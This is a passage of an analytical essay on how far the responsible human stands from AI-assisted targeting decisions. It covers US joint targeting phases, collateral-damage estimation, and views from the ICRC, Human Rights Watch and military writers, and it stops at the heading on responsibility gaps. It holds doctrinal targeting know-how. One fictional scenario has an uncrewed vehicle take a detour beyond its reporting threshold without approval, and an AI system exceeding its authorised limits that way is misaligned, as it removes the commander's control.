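# How far from a decision can the responsible human stand in AI-assisted targeting

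## How an AI-assisted strike is decided, and what "distance" means

AI-assisted targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to help armed forces find, rank and choose what to attack. The software sifts satellite images, intercepted calls, drone video and old intelligence files, and presents possible targets to the people who decide whether to strike. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) point to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as evidence that AI has gone from being a component of single weapons to having a role in planning and commanding whole operations.

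Governments and companies tend to answer criticism of these systems by saying that a human remains responsible for every strike. The value of that answer depends on how far the human stands from the decision. A pilot who watches a building before releasing a bomb and a general who signed a list of targets two days earlier are both responsible for the strike in some sense, but they did very different things with very different knowledge.

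The United States publishes its targeting procedure in detail, and NATO's largely matches it. The main public text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the US services that divides targeting into six phases. Officers still learn these six phases, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026).

### Three duties in every attack

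The law of war puts three basic duties on an attacker. Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. There is no agreed number for "excessive". Precaution means taking steps to check the target and reduce harm to civilians, and calling the attack off if the target turns out not to be military. The treaty rule on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which leaves open how far up the chain of command it reaches.

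Whether a building counts as military can change from one month to the next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that soldiers who move into a school can make it a lawful target, and that it may stop being one when they leave.

### One target through six phases

In an invented example, an enemy force assembles attack drones in a two-story workshop on the edge of a town. Five months before the strike, the enemy moves out and a furniture maker moves in with a dozen workers, but nobody on the attacking side notices.

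In phase 1 the joint force commander, the officer who leads all the services in the operation, sets objectives, including cutting the enemy's supply of drones. The same guidance specifies how certain an identification must be and who may validate and approve targets on the commander's behalf, so much of the later delegation is settled before anyone mentions the workshop.

Phase 2 is target development. Fourteen months before the strike, a database analyst at an intelligence agency recorded the workshop in the Modernized Integrated Database, the US military's central store of target intelligence, which copies its records across hundreds of network nodes. A target developer on the commander's staff now finds the record, opens an electronic folder, adds imagery and explains how destroying the building would serve the objective. Vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional, and their opinion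 does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the purpose of vetting is "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". A board then validates the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when troops may use force). The military lawyer advising the board reads that the building is a drone workshop, which is a lawful target.

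In phase 3, specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. In phase 4, the approving commander normally receives a summary briefing and a prioritized list, and approves, rejects or amends the list. In this example, one signature covers all 80 entries on the list.

In phase 5, the weapon crew plan the flight, confirm that they are looking at the right building, and release the bomb. They must break off if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer military. From the air, though, a furniture workshop looks much like a drone workshop, because both have vans, crates, and men going in and out. Phase 6 is the assessment of what the bomb did, including to civilians, and whether the target needs another strike.

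The manual's sample timetable for air operations covers the 72 hours before the day of the strikes. Staffs usually work on at least five daily strike orders at once: one being assessed, one being carried out and three at earlier stages. The coordination board that reviews the target list deals with future operations, while others handle the current day's fighting.

### Planned and time-sensitive targets

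The workshop is a planned target. It stays in place, so the staff can spend days on it. A truck-mounted missile launcher may be visible for only ten minutes, so crews and operations centers handle such targets through a faster sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete almost all of this sequence alone, with much shorter coordination and approval.

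Some of these fleeting targets are formally classed as "time-sensitive", which means the joint force commander has decided in advance that they are so dangerous or so valuable that forces should drop other work to hit them. Only that commander may put a target in this class. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise making as many of the decisions as possible beforehand and giving the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information. The commander has then judged a kind of target, perhaps weeks earlier, and a more junior officer judges whether a particular truck is of that kind. The standards for intelligence stay the same in principle, but according to the manual, staff may know such targets in less detail before a strike.

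### Where the software enters

Software was part of this process well before the current wave of AI. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs described targeting automation as "decision support technology", used for searching databases, modeling an enemy's power grid or fuel supply, pairing weapons with targets and passing approved lists to the units. They also warned of "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". Their example was weather data that passes from machine to machine until it reaches someone who cannot tell whether a forecaster checked it. The workshop record has the same problem, because it is out of date but looks as tidy as a current one.

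AI adds recommendations to the targeting process. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example. Analysts ask a system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, and each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian damage. A targeting analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system suggests a bomb with a larger blast and gives a new damage estimate. The lawyer and the commander then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians. They make a real decision, but software produced the target list, the strike options and the figures for both risks.

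A decision-support system gathers and analyzes data and recommends targets or actions, while a human formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) places autonomous weapons only in the execution of a mission and decision support across most of the targeting cycle, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it.

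The same hardware can fall into different categories depending on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun cite the Patriot air-defense missile, which has a manual mode in which the operator fires and an automatic mode in which the system does.

Decision support may be the safer of the two because a person stands between the error and the harm, but the software's recommendations shape the decision before that person gets involved. Suppose the software scores 400 buildings and the target developer has time for 20 folders a week. The workshop ranks third, so she opens its folder. She never looks at the other 380 buildings, and she did not choose which ones to leave out. The people after her review the folder she built, which rests on the same old record the software used. Four people approve the target or pass it on, all relying on one fact that none of them tested, so the target may look more thoroughly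 checked than it was. This can happen even if everyone is diligent. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, would make it worse.

Software could also have prevented the mistake. A system that flagged every record older than a year, or detected timber deliveries in recent images, would have helped the developer more than a second tired reviewer. How much such a system helps depends largely on what its designers set it to check.

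### How expected civilian harm sets the rank

Strike approval authority is the rank or office allowed to approve a given strike. It usually rises with the number of civilians the staff expect the strike to hurt. In a passage that The Cipher Brief quotes, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual describes procedures for referring higher-risk attacks to more senior commanders.

The level of command that must approve a strike depends partly on an estimate of collateral damage. The Joint Staff's briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) sets out five levels of analysis. At the first level, staff check whether anything civilian lies inside the weapon's hazard area. If so, they move on to refinements such as a different weapon, fuse or direction of attack. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level, using the area affected, the likely population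 density by day or night, and a casualty factor. The officer must then ask whether the harm would be excessive and whether the rules of engagement require a decision from the next level of command. Targets still rated "high" at the fifth level normally go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The instruction behind the method has since changed; the version cited in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's (2026) course for damage analysts dates from July 2024.

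Commanders can change the threshold. In the campaign against ISIS, the head of US Central Command, who oversees the whole Middle East, at first had to decide whether the risk was acceptable for strikes that might kill civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that the coalition later let the commander of the task force fighting ISIS, or his deputy, decide. For some years US forces also set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander could not approve a strike alone. Defense Daily reported the dispute that followed when the number was removed from US doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that without it nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimates are rigorous. The 2018 manual tells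 commanders not to decide by casualty figures alone. That is sensible guidance for judgment, but it makes it harder to say afterwards that a particular officer should have passed the decision up.

None of this would have helped in the invented case. The record lists the workshop as military, so the staff count no civilians inside it, the estimate of harm comes out low, and the strike stays at the ordinary level of approval. Requiring higher approval when expected harm is high catches strikes that staff already know to be dangerous to civilians, but not a mistake about what the building is.

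### Four senses of "responsible"

The bomb kills nine of the furniture workers. Anyone who asks who is responsible could mean one of four things. Causal responsibility belongs to everyone whose act or omission contributed to the deaths. Role responsibility is the duty, fixed in advance, to see that something is done properly. Accountability is the obligation to explain a decision afterwards and face consequences for it. Liability means being legally punishable or bound to pay compensation.

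A person can easily bear one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. The crew caused the deaths most directly, but they may have failed in no duty if they hit the building they were ordered to hit and saw nothing wrong. The database analyst helped to cause the deaths by leaving the record alone, but she failed in her role only if reviewing it was her job, and her agency may never have given that job to anyone. If the lawyer had asked for fresh images and the staff had overruled him, he would have done his duty and contributed nothing to the deaths, but an inquiry would still want to hear from him. A general who took over the command the next morning might have to explain the strike to a legislature despite having had no part in it. As for liability, all five honestly believed they were dealing with a drone workshop, and serious crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so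 the state might owe the families money while no individual can be punished.

Role responsibility is the kind that armed forces can assign beforehand, but they do not always assign it precisely. The instruction quoted in the Joint Staff briefing made positive identification of the target "an inherent responsibility" of commanders, observers, weapon operators, intelligence analysts and targeting staff. A later version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), rewords one question to make clear that identification is not primarily the damage analyst's job. That division of labor is reasonable, but when so many people share a duty, each can reasonably suppose that someone else has carried it out.

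### Five measures of distance

Distance here means how far a responsible person is from a strike, as measured by time, rank, causal steps, knowledge of the target, and the number of targets that one approval covers. Blanchard and Bruun similarly describe autonomous weapons as acting at a geographic, temporal and "epistemic" (knowledge-related) distance from their operators. Geography matters less for this question, because a drone crew on another continent may watch a building for hours while an officer ten miles away has only its coordinates.

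The figures below are for the invented case. The number of causal steps is how many of the other four people still have to act before the bomb falls. For those who approve nothing, the last column gives the number of targets they handle together.

| Person | Time before impact | Rank | Causal steps | Knowledge of the workshop | Targets covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database analyst | 14 months | Civilian, outside the chain of command | 4 | Good, but long out of date | About 2,000 records |
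| Target developer | 6 days | Captain on the staff | 3 | The whole folder | 1 |
| Lawyer | 3 days | Major, advises only | 2 | The folder's main points | 30 at one board meeting |
| Approving commander | 2 days | Lieutenant general | 1 | A line on a list and a briefing | 80 |
| Weapon crew | Under a minute | Captain | 0 | Coordinates and a live picture | 1 |

A person can be close to the decision by one measure and far from it by another. The crew are nearest in time and in causal steps, but they know little about why the building is on the list. The developer knows the most but cannot approve anything. The commander is one step from the crew and has the authority to stop the strike, but has spent perhaps a minute on it. Moving the approval to a higher rank would bring in someone with more authority but, very likely, less knowledge of the workshop. Cutting the list from 80 targets to 10 would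 give the same general more time for each without changing their rank or place in the chain.

AI can shorten or lengthen these distances. It can put the full folder and that morning's images on the commander's screen, which shortens the distance in knowledge. It can also produce targets so quickly that the list grows from 80 to 800 while the meeting stays the same length, leaving a tenth of the time for each target.

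## The view that a human must judge each target close to the attack

One view is that a person must judge each target shortly before the attack, knowing what is there at the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war, comes close to this view. Its president, Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council in *ICRC president* that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. The ICRC's observer at the UN, Mosquini (2026), warned in *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war* that AI in military decision-making increases the distance between operators and the effects of their decisions "both physically and conceptually". Human Rights Watch, many states and some soldiers make similar arguments.

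They do not all put it the same way, and none of them names a maximum distance. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An attack is lawful only if this target is a lawful one in present circumstances, and someone has to judge whether it is.
2. Only a person who knows those circumstances can make that judgment.
3. A person who did not make the judgment cannot answer for it.
4. So the person responsible for a strike must be close to it.

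### Whether the law requires a judgment about each target

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the fullest legal case for this view. The ICRC argues that distinction, proportionality and precaution all presuppose human judgment in context, because the status of a target depends on facts that change. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops to the front is a military target only while the army is using it that way. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be a lawful target if he means to help the enemy, but not if he wants them for personal gain. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look much like a soldier about to shoulder one. A fighter who is wounded can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

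Some objects have a more stable status. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives "by nature", in legal terms. Other objects, such as the drone workshop in the earlier example, become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use.

However, the ICRC does not require a judgment at the last moment in every case. An autonomous weapon strikes after the last human act, yet the ICRC does not conclude that all such weapons are unlawful. It places the judgment at activation, when the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that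 are military by nature and to ban those that target people. It later regretted that treaty talks had produced no clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC 2026).

The law requires a judgment about the specific target that still holds when the weapon hits it. A judgment made several hours earlier may be good enough for a warship at sea, but often will not be for a person, a truck or an ordinary building.

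### Who knows the circumstances

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes how an officer can have plenty of information and still lack this knowledge. If the software's inferences are unreliable and the screen does not show it, the officer applies the law to a picture of the situation that he or she cannot test. This is a good argument for giving the officer better knowledge, but a weaker one for moving the officer closer, because people close to a target can be badly wrong about it.

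Ramos (2026), a soldier who supports this view, illustrates it in *We Shot the Wrong People* with his account of leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

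He was about as near to the decision as anyone could be, and every report he had supported the same wrong conclusion. He grants that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting the machine make the decision. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behavior. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he thinks that more data will not change that in close combat.

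That last claim is a forecast about technology, and I would not want the whole position to rest on it.

The ICRC's version is stronger because it depends on whom the law addresses. Commanders and combatants hold the legal duties, however well a machine can classify targets.

Some of the relevant facts are also known mainly to people far from the target. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might split a coalition or anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, and the people who know about such risks usually work at a headquarters or in a ministry. Moving the whole decision to someone beside the target would add some knowledge of the target but lose some of this political knowledge.

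### Answering for a judgment someone else made

The argument is weakest in its claim that people cannot answer for judgments they did not make. Armed forces constantly expect officers to answer for other people's judgments. Ramos relied on what his snipers and gunners reported, and he answered for the result because he gave the order. A general can explain a subordinate's strike to an inquiry and be removed from command because of it.

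A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. Khyati Singh argues in *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that an operator without the time or information to contest a confident recommendation is legally responsible for outcomes they could not realistically predict or prevent. Punishing that operator would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next mistake, because the next operator would be in the same position.

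Whoever answers for a strike needs a real opportunity to affect it. An officer who reviews the target an hour beforehand may have one, as may a more distant officer who chose the software, set the pace of strikes and decided which checks to require.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control requires that humans understand and influence each use of force enough to be answerable for it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates for engineers. Under the tracking condition, the whole system of people and machines must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and its possible effects.

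A targeting process tracks a reason if its decisions would change when the relevant facts change. For example, the fact that civilians work in a building is a good reason not to bomb it, and a process that tracks this reason would take the building off the target list if civilians moved in. In the workshop case, the furniture makers moved in and the building stayed on the list, so the process failed the tracking condition even though a crew was looking at the building less than a minute before impact.

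Neither condition requires the human to act close to the time of the attack. Suppose an officer had approved a rule months earlier that made the software remove any building nobody had confirmed as military in the previous 48 hours, and that the officer understood the rule and its gaps. The workshop would have dropped off the list. Tracing can also lead to a designer, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that if a system's operators were not at fault, accountability may move to designers who failed to understand the system.

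*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to an action, and distal reasons, which are more general and remote. A system can track the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track the distal ones. In the example, the bomb went exactly where the crew intended, but the general's aim of cutting the supply of drones without killing civilians had no effect on where it fell.

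Defenders of nearness can reasonably reply that in war the decisive fact often appears late, as when a family walks into view or a soldier raises his hands. Something must be able to respond in those last minutes, and in a crowded town they would trust only a person to do it. On this reading, nearness is a practical means of tracking, and its value depends on how likely a late change is and whether the person nearby can see it and stop the strike.

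### What the view would demand of decision support

A person who must judge each target needs time, though none of the three sources below gives a number of minutes. Singh wants legal reviews to set realistic time standards, and Human Rights Watch wants speed and scale kept within users' cognitive capacities. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down parts of the process.

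Any minimum review time limits the number of strikes unless the force hires many more reviewers. At 20 minutes per target, one officer needs almost 27 hours to review a list of 80. A list of 800 takes about 267 hours, or 27 officers each working a ten-hour day. A minimum also reduces the speed for which armed forces buy the software.

The reviewer also needs independent evidence. More time would not have saved the furniture workers if the reviewer had spent it rereading the same folder. The ICRC recommends that users never treat the software's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, that they check it against all other reasonably available intelligence, and that the interface show how current the underlying data are. Independent evidence becomes harder to find as the software improves. If a system already takes in every satellite image and intercepted call, few other sources remain,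 and the best available check may be an analyst who reads the raw material without seeing the recommendation.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to refuse. Singh would let an operator dismiss even a recommendation with high statistical confidence, based on context or a "gut feeling". This power means little if refusing requires a written justification while approving takes only a click. The ICRC also asks for reviews after each use of how people responded to the software's outputs, and for a procedure to suspend a system that proves unreliable.

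Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until such safeguards exist. In *UN Security Council*, Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, warned that without such safeguards, speed and scale might lead to "simple rubber-stamping". Experiments could test whether reviewers with enough time and authority would catch errors.

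### Missile defense, human error and artillery

Some attacks leave no time for a person to judge. A missile that appears 10 kilometers from a ship and flies at 300 meters a second arrives in about 33 seconds. The ICRC accepts that navies use automatic defenses against such missiles because the target is military by nature, civilians are usually absent, and a human supervisor can cancel the engagement. Ramos makes a similar concession for the open ocean and high altitudes. These exceptions are sensible, but they show that the target's stability matters more than how close to the attack a person judges it.

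Lack of time is harder to defend as an excuse when an army is choosing buildings to bomb. The law requires feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot adopt a faster method of attack and then say it had no time for the checks it skipped. The argument is persuasive for a planned target such as the workshop, but it does not settle the case of a mobile launcher that will fire in ten minutes, because there the enemy has created the time pressure.

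Another objection is that humans near the fighting are tired and frightened, and machines might make fewer mistakes. Droege replies that promoters have made similar claims about new weapons before. They advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. That history is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show how often any present system makes mistakes. If software proved more accurate at identifying a certain kind of target, insisting on unaided human judgment would lead to more deaths. Ramos's account suggests a compromise in which software can warn against a strike but only a person can decide to carry it out. That would have given him the warning he lacked and left the decision to him.

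The hardest objection to answer is that armies have long separated the decision to attack from its effect. Artillery crews fire at targets they cannot see. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometers an hour takes an hour to reach a building 800 kilometers away, and a family could enter the building in that time. Summers answers that a fire-and-forget weapon carries out a decision a human has already made. The ICRC likewise distinguishes autonomous weapons from those whose user chooses a specific target, time and place.

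The difference in this reply is real, but accepting it means giving up the claim that judgment must come just before impact. If an hour is acceptable for a cruise missile, the objection to a target list approved two days ahead must be that the facts will probably change and nobody will look again. Decision support also seems to resemble artillery, since a person formally chooses each target. Summers disagrees because he thinks AI reaches the verdict itself, faster than anyone can question it. The comparison with artillery therefore holds only if someone on the staff chose the target for reasons they could explain and check.

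## The view that a commander can answer for limits set in advance

On this view, a commander who sets the limits of an AI-assisted strike, perhaps days ahead, is responsible for whatever happens within them. The limits cover the area, the hours, the types of target and the acceptable harm to civilians. The view treats these strikes like other military operations, in which a general with 20,000 soldiers tells a few subordinates what to achieve and what to avoid, leaves the details to them, and answers for the result. Armies could not work if commanders answered only for decisions they made close to the target.

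### Delegation in ordinary command

Many Western armies practice mission command, in which a commander states the goal and the reasons for it and lets subordinates choose the method. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to Prussian reformers who realized, after Napoleon's victory at Jena, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The historian David Stahel, whose work the Australian Army Research Centre discusses, found that Prussian and German armies applied the idea unevenly and never had a "golden age" of it.

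In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant ordered William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources, and left him free to do it his own way. Grant also asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible, and Sherman sent it within a week. Armies now call such a reply a backbrief. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) warns that without one there will be two battles, the real one and the one the commander imagines. It also says that treating mission command as "set and forget" is "a fundamental error", so the commander has to keep checking.

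Commanders can delegate authority but not accountability. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew's negligence causes a collision with another ship. The navy still relieves her of command. Filler explains that leaders lose their posts for failing to build an organization that acts responsibly without constant supervision, not for every failure. If so, the captain's failure happened months before the collision, in how she trained the crew and wrote their standing orders.

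This is a good argument for distance because it bases responsibility on something the distant person did or failed to do. Filler also holds commanders responsible for avoidable deaths if they refuse a tightly constrained system that would hurt fewer civilians.

### "Meaningful human command"

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) introduced the phrase as a way of thinking about weapons that act too fast or too slowly for people to supervise. She proposes an "advance control directive", modeled on the documents patients use to set out what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Before deployment, the commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operators, slowing down events that are too quick to follow. The commander would then sign a directive stating what the system may do and in which conditions, who is responsible for each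 function, and what records the system must keep.

Devitt acknowledges the weakness of her model. Plenty of evidence from medicine shows that advance directives often fail to change what happens to patients, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. She thinks a machine may be easier to plan for, since it cannot change its mind or deviate from the actions its commander authorized.

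Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase but base their account on mission command. They argue that "control", by which they mean direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, suits war badly because an enemy can jam the link and waiting for a human loses the speed that makes the machine useful. They also call it "misaligned with how militaries practically apportion responsibility", because militaries do so through the chain of command that decided to deploy the system and on what terms.

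Their example is a fictional casualty evacuation. A soldier needs surgery, but the threat of anti-aircraft missiles rules out a flight, so the commander gives a spoken order to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks one that is partly under trees, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and requires a report and a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the travel time. The vehicle repeats the order back. On the way it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves.

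A good human subordinate would have done the same. The Australian Defence Force expects subordinates to depart from the plan when they cannot reach their commander and time is short, and to report as soon as they can. But the story is a poor guide to strikes. A commander can usefully approve a detour when the vehicle is halfway along it, but approving a strike after the bomb has landed serves no purpose. The story also fits poorly with Devitt's proposal, which relies on a machine staying inside its limits. Those limits are meant to stop a weapon from attacking something outside them because it inferred that the commander would have agreed.

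Hepworth and colleagues also assess which principles of mission command carry over to machines. They start from a 2020 assessment by the security scholar Robert Bunker, who judged that risk acceptance carries over and mutual trust does not, and gave a "yes and no" to shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. They change the last four to "yes", though they reduce understanding to "functional confidence" and keep initiative within bounds. They keep the "no" for mutual trust because a vehicle cannot trust its commander, even though the commander can have confidence in the vehicle.

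These ratings rest on a literature review and a fictional scenario written so that the vehicle performs as needed. They show that the idea is coherent, but not that any existing machine can be commanded this way. Hepworth and colleagues do not rate verification, the principle that commanders must keep checking, though it may be the most important principle for a distant commander. They note only that technical solutions exist but are hard to scale up.

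### A missile at sea and a list of houses

A commander can reasonably answer for limits set in advance only if three things are true. The commander must know how the system behaves in the conditions where it will operate. The limits must fit the situations that arise. And somebody must notice when the system departs from what the commander intended, and be able to stop it.

Suppose a warship's captain switches on an automatic missile defense for four hours in open sea. It may fire only at objects within 15 kilometers that are heading for the ship, flying below 300 meters and moving faster than 200 meters a second. Cruising airliners exceed that speed but fly at around 10,000 meters, and rescue helicopters are far too slow. The crew have fired the system at target drones and know its faults. The main danger is a friendly jet returning low and fast, so the captain closes that approach to friendly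 aircraft. If the system fires at something it shouldn't, the operator will probably see the mistake within seconds, soon enough to stop it from firing at a second target, though perhaps too late to save the first.

All three conditions roughly hold, and the captain can fairly answer for what the system does, even though nobody judges each missile.

Suppose a general approves rules for striking houses in a city. Software lists 60 houses that fighters seem to be using. For 72 hours, staff may strike any house in one district if its confidence score is at least 0.9 and the strike is expected to kill no more than five civilians. If the scores are accurate and every house is at 0.9, about six of the 60 are wrong, and the general does not know which. The scores may also be inaccurate. Devitt points out that a system can be 95% confident it sees an enemy truck when the enemy has put out cardboard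 cutouts of wheels, because the figure measures how well what it sees fits the model, not whether a truck is there.

The limits are also poorly suited to the city. Relatives from a bombed street may move into a listed house overnight. The limit of five applies to each strike, so the general has in effect allowed up to 300 expected civilian deaths without anyone having to ask again. A mistaken strike may also break no rule. If the bomb hits the listed address, the score was high enough and the estimate was low enough, nobody will notice the mistake unless someone looks at the house beforehand or finds out afterwards who died there.

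The armies' guidance on delegation supports this. The U.S. Army tells commanders to consider risk, trust, and "legal and ethical ambiguity" when deciding how tightly to control subordinates. The Australian Army says that detailed orders that leave little discretion may be necessary where a miscalculation "could be calamitous". Both were writing about delegation to humans, whose judgment they had more reason to trust than an AI system's.

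Better limits would help. The general could require someone to look at each house in the hour before a strike, cap the total number of expected deaths, and order a pause after ten strikes to check the results. But the first limit puts a person back near each decision, and the other two require the general to return to the decision to strike. So in the case of the houses, setting good limits in advance mostly means ordering people to look again.

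### The ninety-second scenario

In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published an officer's account of how delegation can feel to the commander who has to authorize a strike. At 2:47 a.m. a partner country's AI system sends a recommendation with a confidence of 0.94. The target is one of seven on a list, and the pattern of life at the target has been studied for 16 hours by a partner intelligence cell the commander has never met. The commander has 90 seconds to authorize the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

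The people who were supposed to set limits in advance have not set them, and no procedure covers the situation, so the commander invents one. Over the radio, the commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, then questions the partner's intelligence staff and authorizes the strike. The strike is clean, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months. The officer complains that Australia's March 2026 policy on military AI sets out principles, but published doctrine does not yet specify what standard a commander in that position must meet.

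The officer proposes five procedures that units could write for themselves:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one before authorizing.
- Staff flag targets when the data are of unknown origin or come from a partner, or when the model has recently changed. The flag does not stop the strike, but it changes the paperwork and triggers a later review.
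- A second person must approve strikes above a set threshold, such as a given level of expected civilian harm.
- The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether Australian rules allow the strike whatever the partner's standard, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
- After each AI-derived strike, the unit records the model, its confidence and the checks made, and passes the record up for review.

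These procedures are modest and practical, and they give a distant superior something definite to answer for. If a unit had none, somebody failed to write one. They would not make up for a lack of preparation, though. Five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds to ask and answer each. Nobody can find independent evidence about a target in that time, so asking about it is useful only if someone gathered it during the previous 16 hours. The officer ends by reminding readers that Australian commanders can refuse, but an institution that wants them to refuse would also have to accept some missed targets.

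### Whether software can be a subordinate

The main objection to this view is that software is not a junior officer. According to the Association of the United States Army, Bunker wrote that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". An older Australian Army Research Centre post, *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that mission command would break down completely if an AI could not interpret a superior's intent. Language models have since become much better at following complicated instructions, so that version of the objection has weakened.

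A harder problem is that commanders leave things unsaid. A captain ordered to strike houses used by fighters would probably call headquarters after seeing a funeral outside one, even though the orders didn't mention funerals. Devitt accepts that orders for machines must spell out many more options than orders for people. Anything the commander forgets to write down may have no effect on what the machine does.

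No one can discipline software, either. A lieutenant knows that a reckless strike could lead to a court-martial, and can refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of punishment. Engineers can withdraw or retrain a faulty model and correct every copy at once, which an army cannot do with its lieutenants. But until then every copy has the same fault, and the threat of withdrawal does not make a model more careful beforehand.

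Filler replies that weapons have never needed intentions. A rifle does not intend to kill, and nobody holds it responsible for a death. Intent belongs to the person who authorizes force, and the law requires that person to foresee the weapon's effects reasonably well.

The reply is sound, but it narrows the argument. If software is a weapon, its commander must be able to predict what it will do, and cannot excuse a surprise by saying that the system used its initiative. Filler accepts this and says a simpler, more predictable system may be ethically preferable to a cleverer one that nobody understands. A commander who treats software as a subordinate may leave more to its judgment, but then the software's inability to share the blame matters a great deal. Defenders of distance have a stronger case when they treat software as a weapon, but that limits them mostly to cases like the warship.

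### Records and accountability

Another reply is that software leaves a record. A human officer may not remember why one house seemed more suspicious than another, while a system can log every input, score and click. Filler agrees that this can help, but distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which still requires a human being to answer for the consequences.

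In the case of the houses, a perfect log might show that a major opened the file at 3:12 a.m., saw a score of 0.93, and approved the strike 11 seconds later. It would not show whether deciding in 11 seconds was negligent or was what the general's schedule required. Someone outside the unit would have to read the log, question both officers, and have the power to act on the answers. The officer's proposed strike reviews would partly meet this need, since each unit would name who convenes them, but their stated purpose is to improve doctrine.

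A commander can also accept responsibility in public without being held accountable. After a 2017 raid in Yemen killed an American serviceman and, by the military's estimate, caused between four and 12 civilian casualties, the head of US Central Command testified that he accepted responsibility. The Australian Defence Force presents his statement as a model for its commanders, but its account of the episode mentions no consequence for him.

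## The view that no single person can carry the responsibility

Some philosophers argue that with certain machines, nobody has enough control or foresight to deserve the blame, even if a general is willing to take it. They call this a responsibility gap, and think it is a deeper problem than commanders who accept responsibility and suffer no consequence. Other writers think many people are at fault, but each for so little that nobody seems responsible for the whole outcome.

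### The responsibility gap

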